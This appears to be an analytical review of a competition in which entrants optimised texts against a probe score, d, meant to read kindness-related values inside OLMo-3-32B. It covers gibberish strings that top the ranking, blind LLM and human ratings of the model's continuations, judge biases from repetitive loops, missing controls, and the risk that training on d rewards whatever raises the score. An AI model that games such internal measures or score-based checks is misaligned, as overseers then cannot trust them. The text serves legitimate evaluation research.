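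Padia rescored all 618 Season 2 entries with both scores. The ranked score correlated at 0.95 with the Season 2 score. The same optimised string stayed in first place, and none of the top 20 entries was readable English. The second score correlated at 0.84 with the Season 2 score, and 10 of its top 20 entries were readable. Steering Arena attributes the ranked score's result to how close its four layers are to layer 24.

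The second score works better on these entries, but nobody had optimised any of them against it. A search that targeted the lowest cosine might fill the top 20 with unreadable strings again. Readability is also a weak test, since "You are two months old" would pass it.

The formula can also report a gain for a text that lowers the cosine at one layer. Suppose a prompt has cosines of 0.00 and 0.02 at two layers, and a text changes them to 0.05 and 0.01. The lowest cosine rises from 0.00 to 0.01, so the formula gives a gain of 0.01, although the second layer's cosine fell. Computing the change at each layer and taking the lowest would give −0.01. This would be closer to the stated purpose of reporting the layer where a text works least well.

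### What the model writes after a high-scoring text

A text can raise a probe's reading without changing what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this with sparse autoencoder features in a true-or-false task. Removing features that aligned with a probe but had little influence on the model's answer changed the probe's reading by 0.24. Removing features that aligned with the probe and also influenced the answer changed the reading by 0.05 but flipped far more answers.

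Padia tested for this gap in a separate study of the Season 2 entries. OLMo-3-32B continued 50 sentence openings about everyday friction, such as "When the new hire made a mistake, I", none of which was among the 16 scoring prompts. It continued each opening with no added text and with each of seven texts in front, including the optimised winner, the best readable entry, the Italian and the nonsense syllables. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5, then compared the continuations with and without the added text for kindness, with no labels to show which had the added text. Padia gave them each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if the same continuation won both times. One person also rated 54 of the pairs.

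The model wrote more kindly after the winning optimised string. The human rater preferred the continuation with the string by 14 to 2. DeepSeek's kindness ratings rose by 0.56 and Claude's by 0.80, after Padia corrected higher figures that had relied on shifting baselines. The Italian and the nonsense had no such effect. The string's effect is surprising because the search optimised it only against d, not against the model's writing. It was also the only text on which all three raters agreed, and even the plain instruction to be kind produced a less consistent result.

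Some of the improvement may be in coherence. Without any added text, the judges found repetitive loops in 14 and 12 of the 50 continuations, compared with one after the winning string. A language-model judge had also rated the loops that followed the top anti-human text as unkind, so avoiding loops could by itself raise the kindness rating. The human rater's judgments are better evidence because that rater preferred the looping text to ordinary continuations by 14 to 3, a bias that would have worked against the winning string.

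Padia first reported that the top anti-human text made the model's writing less kind, then withdrew the claim because 30 to 39 of the 50 continuations were repetitive loops. The text had made the model incoherent, and it is unclear which of two continuations is kinder when one is just repetition.

Steering Arena lists the lack of a random-direction control as the study's biggest gap. Other published work has found that optimising tokens against a random internal target can change behaviour as much as optimising against the intended one, so the kinder writing may have little to do with d. To test this, Padia would need to search for a string that scores equally well on a random direction and have judges rate its effect.

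The winning string's 19 words include three first names and the words "hurt", "calm" and "misunderstanding", which might be enough to suggest a sympathetic story about people even though the string looks meaningless. The effect remained after Padia excluded continuations that repeated any of those words, but the words could still influence a continuation without appearing in it. Shuffling the string's tokens would show whether the words alone are enough, but Padia has not run that test.

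### d as a measure of values

One successful string shows that a high score and kinder writing can occur together, but a measure must also put texts in roughly the right order. Padia could test this by taking a hundred entries spread evenly over the range of scores, having the model write after each, and correlating the scores with blind ratings on each of the fifteen values. The existing study covers only kindness. A re-rating for honesty showed no significant loss of honesty after the winning string, but 45 of the 50 openings gave the model nothing to be dishonest about, and none of the ratings concerned privacy or accountability.

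The ranking of single texts is already doubtful, as the positions of ".) {}" and "You are two months old" indicate. Averages over many ordinary texts may be more trustworthy, since the rank correlations with the Llama models suggest that part of the score is not specific to OLMo-3-32B. A developer could reasonably use d to look for a drift in tone across thousands of a model's answers, then read a sample to find out what changed. Using d to select answers or train a model would be much riskier, because either would reward whatever raises the score, as Li's search did.
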